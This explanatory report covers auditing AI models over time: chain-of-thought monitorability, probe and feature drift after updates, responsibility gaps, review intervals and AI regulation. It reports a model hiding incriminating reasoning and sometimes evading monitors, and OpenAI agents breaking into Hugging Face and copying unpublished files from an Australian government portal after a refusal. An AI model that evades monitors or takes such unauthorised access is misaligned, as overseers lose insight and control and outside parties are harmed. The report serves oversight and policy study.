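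Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that a model's writing sometimes reflects its internal state and sometimes does not. When they removed directions for fictional scenarios from Sonnet 4.5, its written remarks about a test almost disappeared, so those remarks depended on the model's internal state. In another experiment, they asked the model which of two outcomes it preferred, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The lens displayed "BUT" in capitals right after the forced choice, yet in 88 percent of cases the model argued for that option without any written sign of a conflict. Someone who read only the argument would have misjudged the model's earlier preference.

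Monitorability is a more practical measure than faithfulness. A chain of thought is monitorable if a reader can tell from it when the model is misbehaving, even if the text omits much of the computation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

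In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026), the company's system card calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths. The tests covered both ordinary and adversarial conditions (*Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, 2026). Under adversarial conditions, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

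The same overview describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If the monitor that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, part of that improvement could be due to misbehaviour becoming harder to see. OpenAI also cites other evaluations in which Astra kept within its authorised limits more often, so the improvement is probably not entirely an illusion. But a reviewer who compares last year's flags with this year's still needs to check whether the monitor would catch the same conduct. One way is to plant known violations in both years and count how many it finds.

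Written reasoning could become even less useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) discusses looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times before they produce a token. Experts who spoke to Fortune feared that other companies would copy the method and extend it until nobody could follow the reasoning steps, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. Regulators of banks and hospitals might want one too, since a reviewer who depends on written reasoning would lose evidence whenever the provider switched to a model that writes less of it.

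### Carrying findings from one version to the next

Suppose an auditor spends months studying a bank's language model and builds a probe that detects when the model relies on an applicant's neighbourhood. The bank then installs a new version of the model. Several researchers have measured how well probes still work after such an update.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two openly available models, froze the probes, and retested them after twelve kinds of model update. He judged them by the AUC, the chance that a random prompt with the property a probe detects scores higher than a random prompt without it. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3 percent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent. Probes for personal information failed most often,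 and probes that separated dangerous requests from similar but harmless ones were much less affected.

The information was usually still in the model. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mainly moved the pattern that the old probe detected. He also repaired old probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a conversion between their activations. This worked on all 111 failures he tried. An auditor can use this method only if the bank has kept the old version.

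Other results depend on the model and where it is probed. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found that ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter model lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUC (out of 100) after refusal training. Probes that described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples lost much less. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship between base models and their finished versions. The transferred probes worked almost as well while the model was reading the text. But at the position where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the finished version read the information less well in four of six model families.

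A probe can also keep its AUC but become useless at its old threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 percent of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every prompt's score, the same threshold flags about 15 percent. The AUC doesn't change, because harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones exactly as often as before.

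In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found almost this case in practice. They froze probes and thresholds across 16 public model updates and made 18 comparisons. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless prompts that were flagged, at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, yet the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts corrected the false alarm rate in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. A bank could do that with little effort after every update, but it would have to know that an update had happened.

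Sparse autoencoders are harder to compare over time, because they can differ even when the model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting values. For Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, two autoencoders shared only 30 percent of their features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 percent of features were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 features at a time, but almost none were when it could use 256. An auditor who trained a new autoencoder each year might report that a feature for poor neighbourhoods had disappeared, even though the bank had not changed the model.

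This instability may matter less than it appears to from the percentages. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while each unstable feature had little effect on its own. The unstable features often came from a small group of directions that every autoencoder found but divided into different features. Auditors could therefore compare these groups rather than single features.

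It would also help to keep the old autoencoder. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma models to versions of those models with some of their weights removed. For Gemma 3, the share of variation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce rose only from 1.1 to 2.4 percent after one method had removed half the weights, but reached 7.7 percent after a cruder method. For Gemma 2, the autoencoder already missed 26.7 percent on the intact model, so it would be a poor starting point for comparison. Good reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature still means the same thing, so an auditor would have to check that with new examples and interventions.

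Auditors could match features between versions by adapting the method of *Features have life history. And we should care*. The method runs the same texts through a model at two stages of its training, compares when each feature is active, and pairs the features to maximize total similarity. It discards pairs with a similarity below 0.5. But two stages of one training run are probably more alike than two commercial releases, which may differ in size and design.

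Published measurements of whether circuits or written explanations carry over between commercial releases are hard to find. Outside researchers rarely have the parameters of successive commercial models, and tracing a circuit even once takes a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues made a related comparison, between a base model and the finished model Anthropic made from it. Both read a message from someone who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and whose pain had gone. At the same word, the lens displayed "pain" and "now" in the base model, but "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the finished one. An auditor who had described the base model as tracking the patient's symptoms at that word would have to correct the description for the finished model.

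## Deciding who must answer for a decision

Suppose an auditor finds that a bank's model has been lowering applicants' scores because of their childhood addresses. Somebody has to answer for it, but everyone involved may be able to say truthfully that they didn't know about the penalty and couldn't have stopped it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where a learning system causes harm but no person seems to meet the usual conditions of responsibility.

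### Knowledge, control and machines that keep learning

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from two conditions for responsibility. A responsible person must know the relevant facts about what they are doing and must have control over it, meaning they can choose among suitable alternatives in light of those facts.

For ordinary machines, these conditions lead to a simple rule. While the machine behaves as its operating manual describes, the operator answers for the results, because the manual gave her the information she needed to control it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers. Sometimes neither is at fault, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole because a sandstorm hides the hole and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Society then blames nobody and shares the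 cost.

Matthias thinks this rule fails for machines that keep learning after release. One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own parameters since delivery, so nobody at the factory could have predicted its behaviour that day. The building's operator never chose to leave him there, and no manual could have warned her about behaviour that developed later. Better engineering would not remove such mistakes, because a lift that learns by trial and error has to try things that may fail. Control passes from the programmer to the machine's surroundings, where many people influence its behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. Matthias concludes that society must either give up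 such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

The argument is much stronger for a model that updates itself every day than for a network that stays fixed after launch. A bank with a fixed network can test the exact system that will make its decisions. It can then estimate how many applicants the model will wrongly refuse, though not which ones. If 3 percent of refusals in a good test are mistaken, a bank that refuses 10,000 people can expect about 300 mistakes. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That seems too quick, because a manager who knows about the 300 and launches the model anyway has made a choice that a regulator can ask her to defend, even though she intended none of those refusals.

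If the model keeps learning, the 3 percent figure may be out of date within months, and the manager may not know how the model now behaves. But the regulator can still ask why she let it keep learning without testing it again.

### Four gaps, and some ways to close them

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. Whether that is right depends a lot on which kind of responsibility is missing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of gap and think that Matthias described only the culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame for a wrong.

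They call another the moral accountability gap. People normally explain their reasons to one another, but a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell her patient why she reached her conclusion. The public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe explanations to a public forum. It grows when discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and outside contractors, whom citizens can't meet. The active responsibility gap opens when people who build or use AI don't recognise a duty to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For instance, an IT manager might sincerely believe that her product's effects on users' privacy are not her concern.

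The distinction considerably weakens Matthias's conclusion when the topic is accountability in Bovens's sense, a duty to explain oneself to a forum that may impose consequences. An actor can have that duty without deserving blame. If nobody at the bank could have foreseen the penalty for childhood addresses, the applicant may have no one to blame, but the bank still owes her and the regulator an explanation.

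Under strict liability, the bank would have to compensate a wronged applicant whether or not anyone was to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that this helps victims, but warn against relying on it alone. Liability normally requires provable harm, so a bank that ran an untested model for a year and happened to cause no such harm would pay nothing. A rich company may also find it easy to pay. Matthias seems to share this last worry. He told The Irish Times (2023) that society can't close the gap without taking on the big technology companies and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

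Another approach assigns duties to each role before anything goes wrong. Suppose the head of lending must have the model tested every quarter for differences between groups. She skips two tests, and during that time the model begins to penalise applicants for where they lived as children. Nobody has to show that she could have predicted this. She knew about the tests and could have ordered them, so she meets both of Matthias's conditions for being responsible for skipping them.

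This deals with most of his problem, but not with a case where she ordered every test and the tests missed the penalty. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think society can accept such cases if the risk is as low as technologically feasible, just as it accepts a bridge collapsing despite all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that engineers left to settle it might excuse one another in good faith. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have been moving away from relying only on professional opinion for much the same reason.

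People can also answer for choosing an opaque system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager at a car company may be to blame for what a vehicle does if they put it on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. They therefore hold that closing responsibility gaps doesn't require explainability. They also think explainability isn't enough to close them, since a system may become understandable only after the harm, and only to a few experts.

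How much blame someone deserves for choosing a system no one can explain depends on the alternatives. Matthias assumes there are none, because tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complex for simple, fixed programs. One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. A clinic there has a good defence for using a network it can't explain. A bank usually lacks that defence, because a readable points score often predicts about as well from data like income and debt.

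### Many hands in one refusal

Responsibility can also disappear because too many people share in a decision. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this as the problem of many hands. He was writing about public officials, and the problem can occur without any machine learning.

Suppose a mortgage applicant would have scored 0.55 two years ago, when the bank's cut-off was 0.45. Since then, a data supplier has recorded a wrong address for her, which takes 0.04 off her score. The model's provider has updated the model, which takes off another 0.04. The bank's risk manager has raised the cut-off to 0.50. The applicant now scores 0.47, and the bank refuses her. She would still have been approved if only two of these changes had been made. Each party can therefore say that its own change would have done no harm by itself, even though she would have been approved without it.

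It helps to ask what each party can actually explain:

| Party | What it can answer | What it can't answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where the address came from, and when anyone last checked it | Whether the address lowered the score |
| Provider | What data and tests it used, and what it changed in the update | Why the bank uses the model for mortgages with a cut-off of 0.50 |
| Bank, as deployer | Why it chose this model and cut-off, and what it has checked since | What the update changed inside the model |
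| Loan officer, as operator | What she saw, and whether she could overrule the score | Why the model gave 0.47 |

The applicant's main question is whether anyone may hold her address against her. The bank should answer it, because the bank decides whom to lend to. She applied to the bank and has probably never heard of the supplier or the provider, so it would be unreasonable to make her collect four partial answers. The bank should have to assemble them, so its contracts must entitle it to information from the other companies.

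Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a condition called tracing, which would reveal the weak points earlier. For every relevant action of a system, at least one person should understand the system's abilities and limits, and know that others may legitimately hold them to account for what it does. The bank could try to name these people before launch. It might find that the loan officer has the formal power to overrule a score but does not know when the model tends to fail.

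Renting the model makes the bank's position harder because it has to explain a model that it can neither inspect nor freeze. Facchini points out that accountability usually rests on an unstated assumption that whoever explains a system also controls when it changes.

The bank is still accountable, but mainly for its own conduct. It can explain why it relied on a model that might change without notice, how it checked for changes, and what it did when it found one. Nobody can fairly expect it to explain the provider's update. Facchini suggests making the provider accountable as well. Someone would then answer for the update if some forum had power over the provider, but a national banking regulator might have none over a company abroad.

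The bank can also reduce its dependence. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020), in *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability*, propose copying a model when a company has neither the model's training data nor access to its internals. The bank could submit many invented applications, record the decisions, and train a readable model to make the same ones. Unceta and colleagues tried this approach on real mortgage-default data, though they call their proposal preliminary.

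If a bank only studies the copy, it has another post-hoc explanation, which may be wrong about some applicants and will go out of date when the provider changes the original. Using the copy to make lending decisions is better because the bank then decides when the rules change. If the copy has inherited a penalty for childhood addresses, the bank can at least see and remove it.

### Whether explanations protect designers

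A refusal letter that gives reasons may affect whom people blame. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations can make an algorithm seem to be at fault. The argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame depends on the reasons behind someone's conduct. A post-hoc explanation appears to give the algorithm's reasons, so readers may see it as an agent that decided badly and lose sight of the people who designed it.

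Blame may also fall on the applicant. If the letter says the bank would have approved her with $1,000 less debt, she may seem to have controlled the outcome, although she neither understands nor controls the model. Since designers choose the explanation, they could use both effects deliberately. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for this way of passing responsibility to an algorithm.

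The argument about algorithms is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite other studies rather than running their own experiment. In these studies people blamed algorithms for harm, and in one they blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. But people blame algorithms with or without an explanation. The further claim that explanations increase the blame rests on research into intention, reasons and perceived ability. Even if explanations do make people blame the algorithm more, they may not make people blame the bank less. Researchers could test this by showing people the same refusal with and without an explanation and asking how much each party is to blame.

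A court can also hold the bank liable whatever the public thinks. Lima and colleagues reply that laws at odds with public opinion may slow the adoption of useful systems, and that opinion influences lawmakers. Misplaced blame is therefore a problem for policy, but a forum that already has power over the bank can still use that power.

Their point about the applicant seems stronger. A letter about the $1,000 draws her attention to her own debts, and she may never ask whether the bank's rule was defensible.

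Lima and colleagues recommend readable models over post-hoc explanations, tests of explanations on the people who will receive them, and laws that set out each party's duties. They also suggest that systems state their lack of intentions alongside their explanations. Readable models may not solve the problem the researchers describe, since even a simple points card gives reasons. The wording may matter more. It is obvious who decided in "We refused you because we count a childhood address against applicants", but not in "The system identified your address as a risk factor".

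### Robodebt

A harmful rule can survive for a long time even when anyone can understand it, as happened with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that Lazar discusses. The program spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her $26,000 for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the program would treat her as having earned that much in each fortnight she was on benefits, and could calculate a debt she didn't owe.

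Many people noticed the error. Recipients complained, and from 2017 members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled against debts based on averaging. The government didn't appeal, but it kept sending notices to other people. It didn't concede in court that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, about four years after the scheme began. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the legal problem in 2014.

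The tribunal could question the decision and cancel one person's debt, but its rulings didn't make the government stop the scheme. The responsibility gap explains very little here, because officials had been warned and had the power to end it. Recipients often had to find old payslips to disprove a debt, so the burden of correcting the rule's errors fell on the people with the least control over it.

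### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating some of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack the platform, which makes the case much closer to what Matthias had in mind.

Investigators could still explain much of what happened. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and others used records and the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct what the agents did.

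They could do this without decoding the networks' parameters. Their sources are weaker evidence of the agents' motives, because written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model. But a forum could ask OpenAI how its agents had been able to attack another company, and who was watching them, without first establishing those motives.

OpenAI was slow to identify the likely source of the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. No established forum had the power to act, either. METR could investigate and publish, but it couldn't penalise anyone. OpenAI later chose to pause part of its training for two weeks, and a US senator opened an inquiry in September.

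Other developers could search their own records for similar conduct. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked hundreds of millions of conversation logs after the attack. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company had found no similar cases on Australian sites.

### The Medicare portal

That hearing concerned another OpenAI agent, which was researching public spending on medicines in June 2026. After a request for data was refused, the agent entered an old portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs social services, and copied unpublished health statistics and internal files. Infobae reported that the statistics were totals and that the government believes the agent reached no personal data.

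OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing the activity of models in training. It told the government 30 days later, on 10 September, in an email to a general address for reporting security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays and worry in Canberra as well. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice.

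Once the government knew, a forum formed fairly quickly. In October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and said the access should not have happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its initial responses "fell short". The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

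Detection and reporting were therefore late, and there were no legal consequences. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current law, and that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI faced public criticism and had to apologise. Bovens's definition counts this as a consequence, though it is a mild one for a company of that size.

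Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. He said this had allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. If so, OpenAI shortened the delay by watching its agents more closely and reporting sooner, neither of which required a better understanding of the network's internals.

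On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. It plans to create a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and to require companies to report incidents within a set time, with some protection for those that report promptly. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, and that the government intends to introduce the legislation next year. The government has not yet specified the deadlines or the penalties.

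The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. That would largely avoid Matthias's difficulty, because a prosecutor could rely on a duty the company knew about instead of proving that someone had predicted what the system would do. But lawmakers would still have to say how much prevention is enough, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think nobody has settled.

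## How repeated review is organised and whether it works

Australia's planned regulator will have to decide when to re-examine a system. It could do so at fixed intervals, do so when the system changes, or monitor the system continuously. Committees that oversee research on people use another method, in which approvals expire unless the committee renews them.

| Arrangement | What starts a review | Who reviews | Usual access | What can follow |
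|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal by a research ethics committee | An approval is about to expire | A committee, often at the researchers' own institution | The protocol and the researchers' reports | The committee renews, suspends or ends the study |
| Audit at fixed intervals | A date | An outside auditor or an internal audit unit | Past decisions and documents, sometimes the model | A report, or a penalty if the law provides for one |
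| Audit triggered by a change | A new version, a new use or an incident | The provider, an auditor or a regulator | The old and new versions | The change goes ahead, waits or is reversed |
| Continuous monitoring | Nothing, because it never stops | Mostly the organisation's own software and staff | Live inputs and outputs | An alarm, then an investigation or a shutdown |

### Why a deployed model is not a research protocol

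Under the Common Rule, the US regulation on federally funded research involving people, a committee approves a written protocol. The protocol covers who will take part, what the researchers will do and how they will obtain consent. If a study carries more than minimal risk, the committee normally reviews it again at least once a year. Researchers need approval before they change the protocol, unless a participant is in immediate danger. The committee can suspend a study that breaks its requirements or causes unexpected serious harm.

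That makes the committee a forum in Bovens's sense, with more power than most bodies that review AI. But a mortgage model would fit the procedure badly. A study has a planned end and participants who agreed to join, while the model runs indefinitely on people who only applied for a loan. The protocol also depends on the researchers controlling what happens, but a bank that rents its model does not control when the model changes. If the bank instead retrained its own model every week, the committee would have 52 amendments a year to consider and would probably start approving them without proper review.

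The applicants can also change while the procedure stays the same. If a large employer closes, many people from one group may apply soon after starting new jobs. The bank would not have departed from any protocol, so the committee would hear nothing before the annual renewal, and even then it would rely mostly on the bank's own report.

One feature worth copying is that research has to stop if the committee has not renewed its approval by the expiry date, so delay hurts the researcher. A bank's model, by contrast, usually keeps running until somebody objects.

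### The cost of reviewing more often

Frequent reviews seem obviously better than rare ones, but each covers fewer decisions. Suppose a bank decides 10,000 mortgage applications a year from each of two groups and approves about half in each. Even if it treats both groups the same, their approval rates will differ slightly by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance difference. With approval rate *p* and *n* decisions in each group, it is

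standard error = √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 10,000 decisions per group, this gives √(0.5 / 10,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The table uses the usual test, which raises a false alarm in 5 percent of reviews when no real gap exists.

| Reviews a year | Decisions per group in each | Standard error, in points | Gap that a review would detect four times out of five, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
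| 1 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 52 | about 192 | 5.1 | 14.3 |

A gap of four points would probably show up in a quarterly review, but any single weekly review would catch it only about one time in eight. Weekly reviews also produce more false alarms. A bank with no gap at all could expect two or three a year, with a 93 percent chance of at least one. It could use a stricter test to bring that chance down to 5 percent, but a gap would then have to be about 21 points for a weekly review to detect it four times out of five.

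Long intervals between reviews also allow more harm to build up. If approvals for one group fall by six points the day after an annual review, about 600 people will have lost a loan before the next one. With quarterly reviews, the number is about 150. An annual review can also miss a temporary problem. A six-point gap that lasts three months adds only 1.5 points to the year's figure. An annual review would detect that a little more than half the time, while a quarterly review would almost certainly catch the gap.

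A bank can get some of both advantages by checking data from the past month, quarter and year every week, using a statistical test that accounts for the repeated checks. But monitoring can only measure what has already happened, and Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the correct answers, such as whether a borrower repays, may arrive late or never.

### Findings that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for auditing the largest AI developers, would set a different review interval for each part of a company. Once or twice a year, auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as board oversight and the rules for approving a release. A new model or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including the model's behaviour and configuration.

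Each finding would also list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold. A certificate for the bank might cover version 14 with a cut-off of 0.50, as long as fewer than 40 percent of applicants in any group have new jobs. Installing version 15 would suspend it, and so would the closure of the large employer, even though the bank had changed nothing. This would solve much of the problem Facchini identified, that an audit of a rented model can expire without anyone noticing, but only if the provider had to announce its changes.

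Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, reach a similar view about audit units inside AI companies. They expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest and findings about governance to last longest. They cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit could be three releases out of date by the time the next one begins. But audits of behaviour are also the most expensive and delay releases the most, so a company has good commercial reasons to want fewer of them.

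*Frontier AI Auditing* gives rough prices for four levels of assurance, with a warning that they are very uncertain:

| Level | What the auditors do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test the system over weeks or a few months, largely trusting what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Gather their own evidence over months, and check that the audited model is the one in use | $1 million or more |
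| 3 | Monitor nearly all of the company's activities over several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Rule out deliberate, well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. It describes level 3 as very difficult at present and level 4 as infeasible. A bank that uses a points card would need a simpler audit, but checking that the audited model is the one in use would still matter.

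The proposal acknowledges that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be before a finding expires. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, show why this matters for AI systems that companies use only internally, for example to write code or speed up research. Such a system has no customers who need a stable version, so the company can retrain it, connect it to new tools and split it into variants without any obvious moment for a review. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and then changes it daily throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company judged each change separately and found it minor, none would have triggered a reassessment.

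The same could happen at the bank. Suppose it calls a change material if it moves a group's approval rate by at least one point. Twenty updates that each lower the rate by 0.3 points would all pass, and the group would lose six points. The bank could prevent this by comparing each update with the version that the auditors last reviewed, rather than the previous version. The fourth update would then cross the threshold. This requires keeping the reviewed version, which the bank can do with its own model but not with a rented one.

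Kwon and Casper show from the texts of laws and codes that the rules would allow companies to avoid review this way, though they don't report that any company has done so. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a new assessment when a provider has reason to believe that its safety case has been "materially undermined", and the provider makes that judgement. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both cover frontier developers, let each company write its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures.

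### What the rules require

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the clearest example of audits at fixed intervals. It covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, publish a summary, and give candidates a notice that lists the characteristics the tool assesses. The city can impose civil penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

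The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. An employer may not use the tool if its last audit is more than a year old, so the approval lapses much as an ethics committee's does. But the law sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that the city's guidance doesn't require employers to act on the result. A tool with a ratio of 0.3 could therefore satisfy Local Law 144, though the employer might still lose a discrimination case. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone.

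**The EU AI Act** combines record-keeping and monitoring with reviews when a system changes. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

High-risk systems will have to log events automatically, and the companies involved must generally keep the logs for at least six months. If a rejected job applicant complains after a year, the employer may have legally deleted the logs. Banks keep their logs under financial-services law. The provider must also follow a written plan for post-market monitoring, the Act's term for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life.

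A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A system that keeps learning can change without a new assessment if the provider specified those changes in advance.

The Act also comes closer to requiring interpretability than the other rules discussed here. A deployer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, and people significantly affected by a high-risk decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, note that the Act treats explainability as essential to trustworthy AI without prescribing how to achieve it. A points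 card should easily qualify as a clear explanation, but it is much less certain that a list of Shapley values would, because these values depend heavily on the comparison group.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek authorisation for changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for software that reads medical scans might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that the new version still finds at least 90 percent of the tumours in a fixed test set.

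Such a plan largely avoids the difficulty that Kwon and Casper describe, because the regulator agrees in advance on which changes need no further review. The plan can also limit the total change by having every new version tested against the same standard. The manufacturer has to supply test methods and records, but the FDA doesn't require the network to be interpretable.

Since January 2026, **Illinois** has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using zip codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions. An investigator could check for zip codes by reading the list of inputs, even if the model is opaque, but would have to test the model or look inside it to find out whether it infers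 people's neighbourhoods from other data.

| Rule | Interpretability or explanation | Records and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | None, beyond a notice of what the tool assesses | Annual test of selection rates by an independent auditor, with a public summary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Output that deployers can interpret, and an explanation for affected people on request | Logs, technical documentation, lifelong monitoring, new assessment after a substantial modification |
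| FDA change control plans | No readable model required | Planned changes, test methods and an assessment of risks |
| Illinois employment law | Notice that the employer uses AI | No discriminatory effect, and no zip codes as a proxy |
| California SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | None | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents |

None of these rules requires a company to choose an inherently interpretable model. Verma and colleagues' definition of auditability does not require explainability either. They call a system auditable if it can be independently assessed against a standard, although they think explainability makes an audit easier.

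### What New York's audits revealed

Local Law 144 has been in force for more than three years, so researchers have been able to check whether its annual reviews happen. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. A company that says its recruiters weigh the score equally with an interview doesn't have to publish anything, and outsiders can't tell whether the recruiters do that.

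Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They analysed 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations, and found reports for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. An industry report suggests that more than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, though the law would not cover all of that software.

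In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis of 13 reports found that 96 percent of their 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a small share of low ones can be spread over many audits. With many small groups, some ratios will also fall below 0.8 by chance.

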